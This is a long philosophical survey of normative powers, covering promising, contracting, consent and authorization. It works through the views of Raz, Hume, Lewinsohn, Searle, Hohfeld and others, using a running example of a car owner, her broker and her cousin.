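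Others also defend arguments from "it would be better" to "it is". Thomas Nagel, developing an idea of Frances Kamm's, suggests that people may have rights because a world in which nobody may use them in certain ways is better for them. Nagel concedes that such reasoning could not prove that there is an afterlife, but thinks it may be acceptable for moral conclusions. Murphy answers that judging it *better* for human beings to have this protected status is hard to distinguish from judging that they have it. If adding protected beings made the world better, the argument would also apply to trees and cardboard boxes.

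He also warns that the second premise would justify much more than promising. It would imply that governments have the power to impose moral duties on their subjects wherever that is desirable, and many philosophers who accept the power to promise doubt that governments have this power. Raz, who wrote extensively about authority, might not have objected to this implication.

### Kicking a stone in order to be bound

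Lewinsohn defends Hume's other claim, that without a convention nobody could even make a promise. His argument concerns what it takes to act with an aim, and he grants his opponents' moral principles. He begins with a simple one, which he calls the Aim Principle: a person who does something in order to acquire an obligation by doing it does acquire the obligation. Suppose this is true, everybody knows it, and no convention of promising exists. The owner wants to be obligated to drive her cousin to his wedding, and there is a stone on the pavement. Can she kick the stone in order to acquire the obligation?

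Lewinsohn argues that she can't, provided that she is rational and well informed.

1. To do one thing in order to bring about another, a person must believe that the first might contribute to the second. Someone who knows that raising her arm has no effect on the weather cannot raise it in order to make it rain.
2. The owner must therefore believe that kicking the stone might contribute to her having the obligation.
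3. Under the Aim Principle, a kick on its own has no moral effect. She acquires the obligation only by kicking the stone *with the aim of acquiring it*. The kick could therefore contribute only by helping to make it the case that she kicked with that aim.
4. But it can't do that, because kicking a stone with a certain aim is just a more specific form of kicking a stone. Lewinsohn compares Professor Plum, who kills Mr Boddy with a dagger. Plum does not manage to kill him *with a dagger* by killing him.
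5. The owner understands all this, so she cannot kick the stone with the aim that the principle requires.

Lewinsohn illustrates the conclusion with an ascetic who comes to believe that God is pleased by anything people do in order to please him. The belief may comfort her if she has been fasting for years and now doubts that God cares about fasting. But it does not allow her to start squeezing doorknobs in order to please God, because she has no independent reason to think that squeezing them would please him.

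Raz's definition involves communication, so Lewinsohn needs a further step. To communicate an intention, a speaker must at least try to make her listener believe she has it. If both know that nobody could intend to bind herself merely by speaking, the speaker can't sensibly try to convince the listener that she has that intention. Similarly, someone whose listeners know she is sane can't communicate a belief that she can turn invisible, because they will think she is joking or has misunderstood the words.

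A convention removes the difficulty if it attaches the obligation to something other than the speaker's aim, such as a signature or the words "I promise". The speaker can then say those words in order to acquire an obligation, because under the convention saying them helps create it. A convention whose only rule was the Aim Principle would not remove the difficulty.

This appears to rule out many legal powers, since lawyers often say that a transaction requires an intention to change legal relations. Lewinsohn replies that he knows of no legal rule that requires an actual intention of the kind his argument excludes. Some rules require only the intention that a reasonable person in the other party's position would infer. If he is right, the difficult case for Kurki's test, in which courts hold people to what their signatures appeared to mean, is fairly typical.

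### Koch's reply

Replying to Lewinsohn in the same issue of the journal, Felix Koch (2024) thinks the condition in the first step is too strict (*Normative powers without conventions*). A person can pour a glass of water in order to quench her thirst, even though pouring it won't help unless she later intends to drink it. Koch sees no reason why she could count on her later intentions but not on her present ones. It would then be enough for the owner to believe that kicking the stone *with this aim* would give her the obligation.

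Lewinsohn anticipated this move and thinks it has absurd results. He argues that any principled reason for relaxing the condition in this way would justify relaxing it further. We would then have to say that someone who swallows a red pill to learn the truth also swallows a pill of any colour to learn the truth. Koch replies that the relaxed condition is only a minimum requirement for acting with an aim, and that other requirements can explain why the remark about the pill sounds wrong. This seems a good answer, and it leaves the first step of Lewinsohn's argument in doubt.

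Koch also proposes a different reading of Raz's definition. Lewinsohn takes the speaker to communicate an intention to bind herself by uttering certain words. Koch suggests that she communicates an intention to bind herself by uttering the words *with the intention of communicating this*, so nobody has to believe that the words contribute anything by themselves. Lewinsohn objects that, on Koch's reading, an effective promise would require the listener to know that the speaker held the correct philosophical theory of promising, when most people who promise have no such theory.

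In his last point, Koch grants the argument but questions what follows from it. Lewinsohn admits that the Aim Principle would be just as useless if a whole community accepted it, so its problem can't be a lack of social acceptance. A rule such as "whoever says these words must do what she has named" has the same content whether or not anyone follows it, and Koch asks why it could make a promise intelligible only if people follow it. He suggests it may be enough that the people involved can understand the rule and have good reason to believe it.

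A rule that would fill this gap is hard to think of. A moral truth about two particular English words, or about kicking stones, would be very odd where nobody had heard of it. Broader rules, such as a rule against letting down those one has invited to rely on one, are easier to believe without a practice. But Lewinsohn does not count inviting someone to rely on you as exercising a normative power, since the person inviting need not intend or declare any obligation. Koch's last point therefore shows that Lewinsohn's argument does not fully support his conclusion. The case for powers without conventions still depends on Koch's other two replies.

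### Triggering a reason and creating one

Suppose the owner's promise does in some way give her a reason to drive her cousin. It might seem remarkable that she could create a reason just by speaking. David Enoch defends a deflationary view, on which a promise only triggers a reason that the promiser already had conditionally. Before the owner spoke, it was already true that *if* she promised to drive her cousin, she would have a reason to do so. Her promise made that condition true. Lewinsohn lists Enoch among the philosophers who adopted Raz's definition of promising, so one can accept that definition and still think that promises work by triggering reasons.

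Chang, who finds the same structure in MacCormick and Scanlon, agrees that it neatly explains how promises generate reasons but objects that it makes promises ordinary. If the owner punches someone in the nose, she has a reason to make amends, because it was already true that anyone who punches another person has such a reason. Chang looks for a special freedom that promising gives and punching doesn't. People choose whether and what to promise, but they also choose whether and whom to punch. A promise gives a person reasons to do new things, but so does having a child. Promising is easier than punching someone or having a child, but Chang thinks that difference is too trivial to matter. In all three cases, a principle the person did not choose determines which reasons follow.

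Chang proposes that in some cases people literally create reasons by willing them. She compares this to inventing a word. If someone stipulates that "vallume" means "beautiful light that is hidden", the word has that meaning because they gave it that meaning. A man whose doctor tells him that he is ten pounds overweight already has a reason to give up sugar, because health is good or because he wants to be healthy. Chang thinks that by committing himself he can make the same fact a further reason, one that exists because he willed it. He can do this only when the reasons on each side have no common unit of measurement, since otherwise their weights would already be settled and he could add nothing by willing. She believes that most choices meet this condition.

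The wedding promise is a case where the two views differ. In the table, the owner is assumed to have other good uses for her Saturday, with no way to measure them against her cousin's wedding.

| What the owner does | If promises trigger reasons | If willing creates reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I promise" and commits herself | She has a reason, because a principle about promises now applies to her | She has a reason, because she committed herself |
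| Says "I promise" with no inner commitment | She still has a reason, if the principle covers insincere promises | Her will creates no reason, so any reason must come from elsewhere |
| Commits herself silently and never tells her cousin | She has no reason from promising, because she has made no promise | She has a reason |

The last two rows suggest that Chang's account fits private resolutions better than promises. People normally think an insincere promise is binding, and a silent commitment gives the cousin nothing to complain about if the owner stays at home. Chang says only that promising may involve the kind of power she describes.

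A defender of triggering could also accommodate Chang's account by adding a principle that anyone who commits herself under the right conditions has a reason to act accordingly. Chang would insist that the commitment itself makes the fact a reason, whatever principles are also true. The two sides can then agree about which reasons the owner has on any given day and disagree only about what explains them. A program that recorded the owner's duties before and after an ordinary sincere promise would record the same duties on either view.

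### Promising where no practice exists

Other philosophers hold positions between Raz and Hume. T. M. Scanlon thinks promises bind because the promiser has deliberately assured someone that she will do a certain thing, and Murphy reads this as making promising neither a convention nor a normative power. David Owens appeals to people's interest in having authority over what others do, even when they gain nothing else from it, but he ties the power to an existing practice. Seana Shiffrin argues that people must have the power to promise because they could not have morally adequate relationships without it. Chang is unsure about this, and recalls the philosopher James Griffin's remark that he had not made a promise since he was twelve and made "arrangements" with people instead.

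These views give different answers when no practice of promising exists. Suppose two castaways come from societies that have never had one. One tells the other that she intends, by saying so, to obligate herself to give him half of tomorrow's catch. He understands her but doesn't change his plans. On Raz's view, she now owes him the fish. On Hume's view, and Lewinsohn's, she hasn't made a promise, and at most he has learned what she expects to do. Murphy would say that she owes him nothing unless he relies on her, while for Scanlon it would matter whether she had assured him.

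Both sides accept that legal rules can confer powers, such as the broker's power to sell the car. They disagree about whether a normative power can exist where no practice recognizes it. If Hume was right, someone could list all the normative powers in a community by studying its law and customs, which are facts about what people do and accept. If Raz was right, that list could be incomplete even if it recorded every law and custom correctly. To complete it, they would have to decide which other powers it would be good for people to have.

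## Deontic powers and collective acceptance in Searle

Hume's view doesn't fully explain how people's acceptance of something could give anybody a power or a duty. The American philosopher John Searle worked on an answer from the 1960s onwards. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) assumes that the world consists of physical particles, some of which make up conscious animals, and asks how such animals could create money, property, governments and marriages. These things exist only because people think they do, yet no one can change the facts about them by holding a different opinion, so a man who believes that his twenty-dollar bill is worthless is mistaken.

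### From a wall to a line of stones

People can have beliefs and intentions as a group. A violinist in an orchestra, for example, plays her notes as part of *our* playing the symphony. Searle calls this collective intentionality and thinks many other animals have it too. People can also assign functions to things. One person can use a tree stump as a chair, and a group can use a log as a bench, a function the log performs because of its shape.

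A pocket knife cuts because of its blade, but other functions don't depend on shape. Suppose a village builds a wall around its houses, and the wall decays until only a line of stones is left. If people still accept the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross, the stones do what the wall used to do. Searle calls this a *status function*, a function that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A banknote also has a status function.

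The wall limited people's ability to enter the village, whether or not they knew what it was for. Anyone can step over the stones that remain, so they don't change the number of places a traveller can reach. If he stays out, he does so because he recognizes that he has no permission to enter.

### Counting as, and declaring

Searle initially used the formula "X counts as Y in context C" to describe how people create statuses. Signing a certain form (X), for example, counts as selling the car (Y) under the local law (C). He calls such rules constitutive because they make new activities possible. People could dine without a rule about where to put the forks, but nobody could checkmate an opponent without the rules of chess. The formula can also apply to its own results. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making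 that promise can count as entering a contract.

Searle later decided that the formula did not cover every case. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he imagines a group who say they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. They treat Sally as the boss, although they have no rule about who counts as one. She has the status because they represent her as having it.

Searle explains institutional statuses using a type of speech act called a declaration. A statement is supposed to fit the world, while an order or a promise is supposed to get someone to make the world fit the words. A declaration does both at once, as when a chairman adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. Searle argues that people create and maintain all institutional statuses through representations that work like declarations. These representations can be implicit, as when introducing someone as the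 president reinforces his position. Searle thinks Russian revolutionaries wanted people to call one another "comrade" because the old forms of address helped to maintain the old ranks.

### Deontic powers

Searle thinks people create statuses to create power. When a community accepts that a woman owns a car, it accepts that she has certain rights over it and perhaps a duty to pay tax on it. He calls the rights, duties, permissions and authorizations that come with a status *deontic powers*, from a Greek word for duty. They can be positive, like the US president's power to veto bills, or negative, like the president's duty to give a State of the Union message.

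Deontic powers influence people by giving them reasons that don't depend on what they want. Searle's example is a talk he has promised to give. When he wakes that morning, he may feel like staying in bed or going to a museum, but he recognizes that he has an obligation and therefore a reason to give the talk. He may then want to give it, but only because he is obligated. People also want money and high office, but Searle argues that these are worth having only if other people recognize them as reasons to act in certain ways, whatever those people want.

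He regards political power as deontic for the same reason. Governments need police and soldiers, but he distinguishes political power from physical force because offices and laws work only as long as people accept them. As evidence, he notes that Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini looked all-powerful from outside but constantly feared subversion. This evidence is weak, since a gang leader who ruled by force alone would fear it too. A better argument is that no ruler can personally force an army to obey, so a ruler probably needs at least some soldiers who think his orders bind them.

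### Searle's "power" and Hohfeld's

Searle's term covers much more than Hohfeld's "power", as the positions of the owner and the broker after her telephone call illustrate.

| Position after the call | A deontic power for Searle? | A power for Hohfeld? |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's duty not to take the car to the scrapyard | Yes, a negative one | No, a duty |
| The owner's entitlement that passers-by leave the car alone | Yes | No, a claim |
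| The broker's permission to drive the car to the buyer | Yes | No, a privilege |
| The broker's authority to make the buyer the car's owner | Yes | Yes |

Only the authority in the last row lets someone change who has which rights and duties. In *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument* (2013), Hindriks objects that Searle seems to have only privileges and claims in mind, and leaves out powers and immunities. He gives the example of money. A shopper who pays for a loaf changes who owns it, so having money is a power in Hohfeld's sense. But Searle's lists include authority and the presidential veto, so it is fairer to say that Searle includes such powers without separating them from the rest.

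Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, objects to calling a duty a power. Searle says that having power over someone means being able to get them to do what you want, whether or not they want to. But if the owner promises her cousin a lift, the cousin gains this kind of power, not the owner. Searle himself says that a promise gives the promisee power over the promiser.

Searle comes close to Hohfeld's distinction between permissions and powers when he classifies statuses. A driving licence permits people to do something they have already shown an examiner they can do. A president's status, by contrast, gives him powers he could not exercise without it. The owner's call gave the broker both permission to drive the car, which he was already able to do, and the power to sell it, which he had lacked.

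Collective acceptance can't give someone the physical ability that a licence presupposes. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, imagines a fully accredited surgeon who is incapable of operating and always leaves the work to colleagues. Everyone accepts him as a surgeon, and he has the right to perform surgery. Miller concludes that he is not really a surgeon, and that having a role's deontic powers is therefore not enough to have the role.

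### A status that people resent

A community can accept a status that many of its members hate. *A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn, 2012) quotes Searle's reply to critics who thought he had forgotten dissenters: "Acceptance, in short, does not imply approval." People often go along with institutions they would like to destroy. Hindriks gives the example of Al Gore, who said, when conceding the 2000 US presidential election, that he strongly disagreed with the Supreme Court's decision but accepted it.

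This makes it easier to see how resented institutions survive, but harder to see why they should bind the people who resent them. Searle has long argued that obligations can follow from purely factual premises. Hindriks reconstructs the argument in detail, and a shortened version for the owner's promise to her cousin goes like this:

1. The owner's community collectively accepts that anyone who says "I promise" makes a promise.
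2. If a community collectively accepts a rule about what has a certain status, that rule is in force there.
3. The owner said to her cousin, "I promise to drive you to your wedding."
4. So she made a promise.
5. By definition, anyone who makes a promise is obligated to do what she promised.
6. Therefore the owner is obligated to drive her cousin to his wedding.

Hindriks thinks the argument is valid and that its second line is crucial. That line implies that acceptance can create obligations without any moral principle, and he finds nothing in Searle's account of acceptance that explains how. The line is easy to defend if the conclusion means only that she has an obligation *according to her community's rules*. Even someone who despised those rules could agree with that. But Searle thinks obligations give people reasons to act, and that claim needs more support.

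The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people accept a rule together when each openly expresses willingness to commit to it jointly with the others, and all of them know this. They then owe it to one another to uphold the rule. For example, a committee member who publicly contradicts the committee's view must make clear that she is speaking for herself. Gilbert regards such obligations as social rather than moral. They outweigh people's preferences, but moral concerns can outweigh them.

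Michael Bratman, another philosopher of shared action, disagrees. He thinks shared intentions create obligations only together with a value, such as being able to rely on an assurance. Gilbert has two arguments against this, which Hindriks thinks her critics have not properly answered. The first is that the promisee has a right to what was promised, which a general principle about assurance doesn't fully explain. The second is that someone who has made two incompatible promises still has both obligations, whereas moral requirements give way to more important ones. For example, if Jane is about to help a child with a hurt arm when an elderly woman collapses beside them, Jane no longer has to help the child immediately. The second argument is weaker because, as Hindriks acknowledges, one could say that Jane still has an obligation to the child, although she ought to act on the other.

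Gilbert says that going along with a rule is often enough to incur its obligations. That is plausible for Gore, who announced his acceptance to the whole country, but less so for a serf who works his lord's land only to avoid a beating by the lord's men, since he has not expressed willingness to commit to anything. His neighbours' acceptance may explain why the lord's status has effects, but it doesn't show that the serf has any reason to obey except fear. *John Searle on the concept of political power, the power of states* (2011) sets a stricter condition for political force, that the people attacked must consider the attack responsible and morally acceptable. Many resented governments would fail that condition, though Searle's idea of acceptance without approval allows for them.

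### A right that nobody recognizes

Miller argues that Searle's account has an unacceptable consequence for human rights. If rights exist only because people accept them, then people in a society where nobody respects human rights have none. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013), also by Hindriks, makes the same objection, that people have these rights even when no one recognizes them.

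Searle treats human rights as status functions. People have most rights because of their place in some institution, for example as owners or spouses, but for human rights the status is being human. He also thinks that recognizing these rights can be justified. His justification for free speech combines a claim about human nature, that speaking is essential to a full human life, with a judgment that speaking freely is valuable. So he could say that the members of Miller's society *ought* to recognize rights that do not yet exist there.

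On this reply, a prisoner whom the government jails for her opinions could correctly complain that people should have given her a right to speak, but not that the government violated a right she had. Most people would think both complaints are true. Searle's justification also makes recognition look unnecessary, because if facts about human nature and value are enough to show that people ought to recognize her right, they may be enough to show that she already has it.

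Flynn suggests Searle would probably reply that deontic powers work by motivating people, so they need recognition to have any effect. Miller agrees that people's respect for a right may depend on the community's attitude, but he calls this trivial and denies that the right's existence also depends on that attitude.

Flynn proposes that some accepted statuses rest on beliefs about how things are independently of anyone's acceptance. She compares them to an umpire's call of "strike". The call makes the pitch a strike for the purposes of the game, but the umpire is supposed to call strikes only on pitches that really were strikes. Similarly, people who accept human rights usually believe that they are recognizing something that was already there. Flynn's account describes their attitude better than Searle's does, but it doesn't answer Miller, because nobody in his example has such a belief.

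The same disagreement can arise over normative powers, for example in an imaginary country where surgeons operate on patients without asking and everyone accepts this. On Searle's account, a patient there has no power to permit or forbid an operation, but on Raz's account she does if it is desirable for people to have that power, even though everyone would ignore her when she used it.

Recognition can also be partial. Searle discusses the economist Hernando de Soto's observation that many people in poor countries live on land that everyone around them treats as theirs, but have no deeds to it, so they can't use it as security for a loan. In Hohfeld's terms, their neighbours recognize their claim that others keep off the land, but the banks don't recognize any power to mortgage it.

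### Money with no physical object

Banknotes were Searle's favourite example of X counting as Y, but most money isn't a physical object. Searle later said that no bank keeps a drawer with each customer's name on it. Barry Smith pressed this point in an exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (also the title of Searle's 1995 book). A bank balance has the status of money, but no object serves as the X. Smith calls such cases "free-standing Y terms" and includes debts and prices. Searle could have denied that a bank balance is really money, but Smith thought this would conflict with Searle's realism about social objects.

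According to the abstract of the exchange, Searle at first replied, in part, that Smith had misunderstood his aim, which was not to analyse "social objects". By 2006 he described Smith's point as an important development and gave more weight to another formula from his book, "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where *S* is a person and *A* is something that person does. On this version, the status of money needs no object, because the deontic power belongs directly to the person who has the money. He compares this to blindfold chess, in which a player who has a queen has a set of permitted moves but no piece of wood. Similarly, the law can create a corporation with officers and shareholders although no physical thing is the corporation.

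Smith (2003) argues in *John Searle* that this answer creates difficulties for Searle's naturalism, the idea that institutions fit into the one world that physics describes. But the revised formula still refers to people and what they accept, and Searle already counts people's attitudes as part of that world. If this is a difficulty, it seems to apply to banknotes too, because the paper they are printed on never explained why anyone had a right to buy things with them.

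A harder problem for Searle is how money relates to the records of it. In *Social Ontology*, Searle warns against confusing a record with what it represents. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, however, he writes that changes in a bank balance consist entirely in changes to the bank's record. Suppose a technician accidentally deletes a zero from an account's record. If the balance is whatever the record says, the owner has lost nine-tenths of her money. If the record only represents the balance, the record is wrong and the bank still owes her the full amount. The second view is surely correct, and it fits Hohfeld's point that burning a contract does not cancel the debt. Smith later gave documents a larger role in *How to Do Things with Documents* (2012), which develops de Soto's idea that many things in modern society exist because paper or digital documents support them.

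Miller doubts that money needs deontic powers. He imagines people who trade rare shells for goods only because each expects the others to keep doing so, and nobody has a duty to accept a shell. But Hindriks points out that buying something presupposes property, since the buyer ends up owning it. If Miller's traders recognize one another's ownership, then a buyer who hands over a shell exercises a normative power, because this changes who is entitled to the goods. If they don't, the trade changes only who physically holds the shells and goods.

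Miller's opposite case is a currency that still has official status after an economic collapse, although hardly anyone will sell goods for it. Hindriks explains that creditors have to accept legal tender as payment for a debt. If courts still enforce this rule, a woman with plenty of the currency can pay off her old debts but can't buy groceries. She still has a power over her creditors' claims, but she can no longer get nearly everything the money once bought.

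Miller also argues that collective acceptance is redundant. He says that accepting someone as a leader is just obeying her because one believes one ought to, and that being a leader consists mostly in being obeyed in this way. But this account simplifies acceptance without eliminating it, since it still relies on the belief that one *ought* to obey. Without that belief, a kidnapper whose victims obey him would also count as a leader.

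### The institution and the single act

People accept the general rule that owners can authorize others to sell their property, and they don't have to accept each authorization separately. If an owner telephones a broker and authorizes him to sell her car, he can sell it as soon as she finishes speaking, even if nobody else in town knows about the call. If his authority depended on the community accepting that this particular broker could sell this particular car, he would have to wait until the news spread. Searle allows for this by distinguishing institutions from particular cases. A particular car can belong to someone only because people recognize an institution of property, and an obligation can continue while everyone involved is asleep.

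Donohue likewise distinguishes why a particular obligation exists from why the practice behind it exists. In his example, Belinda borrows Larry's drill and promises to return it by Friday. Her promise explains why she has to return the drill, while on Searle's view a collectively accepted rule explains why promises have this effect. Belinda exercises a normative power when she promises, but the many people whose acceptance maintains the rule, most of whom have never heard of Larry's drill, are not exercising a power over it.

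Once a rule is in place, people can be wrong about particular cases. If neither chess player notices that a move attacks the king, the king is still in check. Similarly, the broker can still sell the car if his friends wrongly believe that the owner has withdrawn his authority. By contrast, no rule made Sally the boss, so she stops being the boss if the group stops treating her as one.

The owner can withdraw the broker's authority with another call, but she can't abolish the rule that lets owners authorize brokers. A community could abolish the rule by no longer accepting it. If an owner then made the same call to authorize a broker, the broker would have no power to sell the car.

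## What promising, contracting, consenting and authorizing change

Where a community has rules about promising, contracting, consenting and authorizing, its members can use these acts to change rights and duties in different ways. A person who promises takes on a duty, while a person who consents releases somebody else from one. Any of the four acts can be void or voidable. An act is void if it has no legal or moral effect, like the will of the boy of fourteen, and voidable if it takes effect but somebody has a power to undo it. The table describes the ordinary form of each act.

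| Act | Who has the power | What changes | What can make it void or voidable | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | Any competent person, over her own future conduct | The promisor gains a duty. The promisee gains a claim and a power to release her. | Incompetence, deception, threats, or a promise to do something forbidden | The promisee releases the promisor |
| Contracting | The person who makes the offer, then the person who receives it | The offer gives its recipient a power. Acceptance gives each party a duty and a claim. | The same defects, or a missing legal formality | The offeror revokes before acceptance. Afterwards both must agree, unless one has a power to cancel. |
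| Consenting | The person who has the claim | The other person loses a duty and gains a permission | Incompetence, ignorance or pressure | The person who consented withdraws, usually at any time before the act |
| Authorizing | The principal | The agent gains a power to change the principal's rights and duties, and usually permission to use it. The principal gains a liability. | The principal could not validly do the act herself, or nobody may delegate it | The principal revokes or the agent renounces, though outsiders who have not heard may still be able to rely on the agent |

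### Binding oneself

Stone (2020), in *Normative Uncertainty, Normative Powers, and Limits on Freedom of Contract*, describes the power to promise as the ability to intentionally place oneself under a duty to another person to do a certain thing. Before the owner of the car promised to drive her cousin to his wedding, she was permitted to drive him or to stay at home. Her promise ended her permission to stay at home. She now owes him the drive, and he has a claim to it. He also has the power to release her, so if he tells her that he has found a taxi, she may stay at home again.

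Only her cousin can release her from the duty, though she can ask him to. If she could release herself, the duty would last only as long as she wanted, and he would be unwise to plan around it.

The power has limits. Laitinen points out that some actions are already obligatory and others remain forbidden, so people can bind themselves by commitment only to actions that are neither. If the owner promised to help her cousin burn down the registry office, she would not owe him her help. If he got a promise out of her by pretending to have a broken leg, most people would say that she need not keep it once she finds out.

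The power to promise can be useful to the owner, even though promising leaves her with fewer permissions, because it lets other people rely on her word. In an example of Laitinen's, two tired strangers have found shelter in a desert, far from any institution, and each has enough energy to walk to an oasis. One offers to fetch water for both, and the other gladly accepts. The first comes back with no water, and by then the second may be too tired to go himself. Laitinen uses the case to argue that people can bind themselves without an institution, which Hume would deny. The case also shows why the first man would want the power to promise. By giving his word he could get the other man to stay and rest, whereas both would have had to make the walk if nobody could rely on his word.

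Stone points out that promises give people assurance, which helps them act together. She also cites Seana Shiffrin's view that promises help keep relationships equal. Someone whose plans depend on another person's good will is in a weak position, and a promise gives her a claim to rely on instead.

Some philosophers doubt that assurance is the whole explanation. In *The Morality of Promises and Contracts*, Molina (2020) reads Hume, Rawls and Scanlon as explaining the power to promise by its usefulness for something else, such as coordinating with other people or knowing what they will do. Molina sides with Raz and Owens, who think that people have an interest in choosing what they owe to others. Suppose the owner has never missed a family wedding, and her cousin is already certain that she will drive him. A promise can hardly make him more certain, but it lets him decide whether she is free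 to stay away, and she may want him to have that say. Molina's view explains this case more easily. A defender of assurance could reply that the power to promise is useful in general, even if a particular promise adds no certainty.

People can also bind themselves physically. Laitinen's examples of long-term plans include having oneself tied to a post to hear the Sirens sing. The rope took away Ulysses' ability to leave the ship, which reduced the number of outcomes he could reach. A promise to his crew that he would stay would have taken away only his permission to leave, so that number would not have changed.

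### From offer to sale

A contract usually requires two people to exercise powers in turn. Suppose the owner has her keys back and deals directly with the buyer. In Hohfeld's terms, the sale goes as follows.

1. Before the owner makes an offer, the buyer can't impose on her any duty to sell, however much money he shows her. He has a disability and she has an immunity.
2. She writes to him, offering the car for 8,000 dollars. When he receives the letter, he gains a power to bind both of them to the sale, and she gains the matching liability. Neither owes the other anything yet.
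3. She can still revoke the offer. If she does so before he accepts, he loses his power and she regains her immunity.
4. The buyer posts his acceptance. The owner now has a duty to hand over the car and make him its owner, and he has a duty to pay. Each has a claim that the other perform. She can no longer revoke the offer, and he can no longer turn it down.
5. He pays, and she hands over the car and signs it over to him. They have now performed their duties. The claims, permissions and powers that made up her ownership are gone, and he has corresponding ones.

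If they had negotiated in her kitchen, the order would have been the same, but Hohfeld notes that the buyer's power would have expired within a very short time.

Nobody moves the car during the first four steps. After the buyer accepts, the owner can still leave it in the garage, drive it to his house or drive it to the scrapyard, just as she could before she wrote to him. The contract does not physically prevent her from scrapping the car, but if she does, she breaches it and a court can order her to compensate the buyer. To make a breach physically difficult, the buyer would have to get the keys.

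The difference between a claim and a power matters when a buyer pays in instalments. In the sales Hohfeld discusses, the buyer takes the goods home, but the seller owns them until the last payment. Suppose the seller has changed her mind by the time that payment is due. If the buyer had only a claim that she transfer ownership, he would need her cooperation or a court's help. Hohfeld concludes from the cases that the buyer has a power to make himself the owner by paying, whether or not she agrees.

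Molina thinks that contracts are promises and bind for the same reasons. Stone assumes something similar for the purposes of her argument, and treats an agreement as an exchange of promises, or of a promise for consent. For example, one person might promise another a lift to the airport in return for permission to borrow a bicycle. Among the opponents Molina lists, some think that courts enforce contracts only to protect people who have relied on them, and Peter Benson holds that the parties to a contract exchange rights, whereas a promise comes from one side. The five steps are compatible with all these theories because they describe who owes what to whom without explaining why.

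### Sales that somebody can undo

Suppose the buyer is a crook who pays with a bad cheque, and the bank refuses it after he has driven away. Because the owner agreed to sell him the car, he owns it for now, but she has the power to cancel the sale. Lawyers call his title a *voidable title*. If he sells the car to a student who pays a fair price and suspects nothing, the student becomes its owner, and the original owner can no longer get it back. She has only her claims against the crook. Iowa's sales law includes this rule and covers payment by a cheque that the bank later dishonours. Britain has a similar rule in *Part III Effects of the Contract* of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, but there the student gets good title only if the crook sells the car before the original owner cancels the first sale.

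If a thief had taken the car from the garage instead, the owner would never have agreed to sell it to him, so he would have no title for her to cancel and normally none to pass on. The thief may have the same keys as the crook and sign the same form, but only the crook can make the student the car's owner.

### Waiving a claim

Consent removes a duty that somebody owes to the person who consents. Stone describes it as a person's power to determine whether someone else wrongs them by doing a certain thing. When the owner of a house calls "come in", she waives her claim that the visitor stay out. She can waive only her own claims, so if a lodger rents the upstairs room, the visitor still has a duty to the lodger to stay out of that room.

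Consenting to something does not amount to promising to let it happen. The householder can change her mind as the visitor comes in, and he then has a duty to leave. Hohfeld quotes a judge who held that a permission to use land never becomes an interest in that land, however long it lasts. A neighbour who has parked in the owner's drive with her permission for ten years must park elsewhere when she withdraws it.

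Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Some think consent is a communicative act, so nobody consents without expressing it. Others think it is a state of mind, such as a decision to allow something, and that words and gestures are only evidence of it.

The two views of consent have different implications when a woman decides on Monday that her neighbour may borrow her ladder but forgets to tell him. On Tuesday he climbs over the fence and takes it, thinking that she would object. If consent is a state of mind, he has not wronged her, although he thinks he has, but if it is a communicative act, he has wronged her even though she doesn't mind.

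Defenders of the state-of-mind view can say that the owner's claim exists to protect her choice about the ladder, and she had already chosen. The neighbour showed he was willing to steal, but that is a different complaint. Opponents can reply that people often make a decision privately and reconsider before they speak. Until the owner tells her neighbour, he can't know that he has permission, and it seems strange that his duty could change whenever she privately changes her mind.

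The opposite case better supports the communicative view. Suppose the householder calls "come in" out of politeness while privately hoping her visitor will go away. On the state-of-mind view, he enters without her consent, even if nobody could blame him. Most people would say he has permission. But for surgery or sex, many would want actual willingness as well as the words, so the same answer may not suit every kind of consent.

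Laitinen does not have to choose between these views, because in his examples of consent the other person knows about it. But the choice matters to anyone trying to work out people's rights from a record of their behaviour. If consent is a state of mind, a complete record of what the owner and her neighbour said and did on those two days might still not show whether he wronged her.

### Capacity, information and freedom from pressure

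Laitinen takes three conditions for valid consent from the philosopher Kent Hurtig. The person must be *competent*, which means that her mind is mature enough and not impaired at the time, for example by serious intoxication or excruciating pain. She must *know* the relevant facts, including what the other person is trying to achieve and the likely benefits and risks. And she must act *voluntarily*, without coercion, manipulation or undue persuasion. A patient fails the first condition if she signs the consent form while delirious, the second if the surgeon conceals the risk of paralysis, and the third if her husband threatens to leave her unless she signs. Hurtig also thinks some acts, such as enslaving someone or killing him for a trivial reason, are wrong even with valid consent.

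The *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out American agency law's detailed version of the information condition. It is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Suppose the broker wants to buy the owner's car himself. He normally has a duty not to deal with her as an opposing party. She can waive that duty, but her consent counts only if he acts in good faith, deals fairly with her and discloses every material fact that he should know would affect her judgment. He may leave out facts that she has indicated she already knows or does not wish to know. A person can therefore give valid consent without knowing every material fact, if she has chosen not to know the rest.

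Freedom from pressure is harder to define when nobody makes a threat. Suppose a woman who is poor because of past injustice sells her car for half its value to pay the rent. The buyer has not coerced her, and she understands the deal. Stone asks whether the bargain is valid even though the buyer profits from an injustice. She notes that the unjust distribution of wealth affects almost every price, so a rule against all such bargains would invalidate most transactions in the economy.

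Stone's answer rests on the view that people need normative powers because they are often uncertain about what morality requires, and an agreement can settle the matter between them. An exercise of the power is valid only if it is a reasonable way of settling that uncertainty. The sale at half price might bind both parties if it were a reasonable response to the injustice between them, but not otherwise. The usual three conditions concern the person who consents, and somebody can often check them before relying on her word. A drawback of Stone's answer is that a buyer would find it much harder to tell whether an agreement is a reasonable response to an unjust economy.

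### Does consent change what anyone ought to do?

Hurtig uses the conditions on valid consent to argue that consent never changes what a person ought to do overall. He calls consent *transformative* if there is decisive reason against an act before the consent but not afterwards. There is decisive reason against an act when the balance of all the reasons is against it. Many people assume that consent regularly makes this difference, for example by making it all right for a surgeon to operate.

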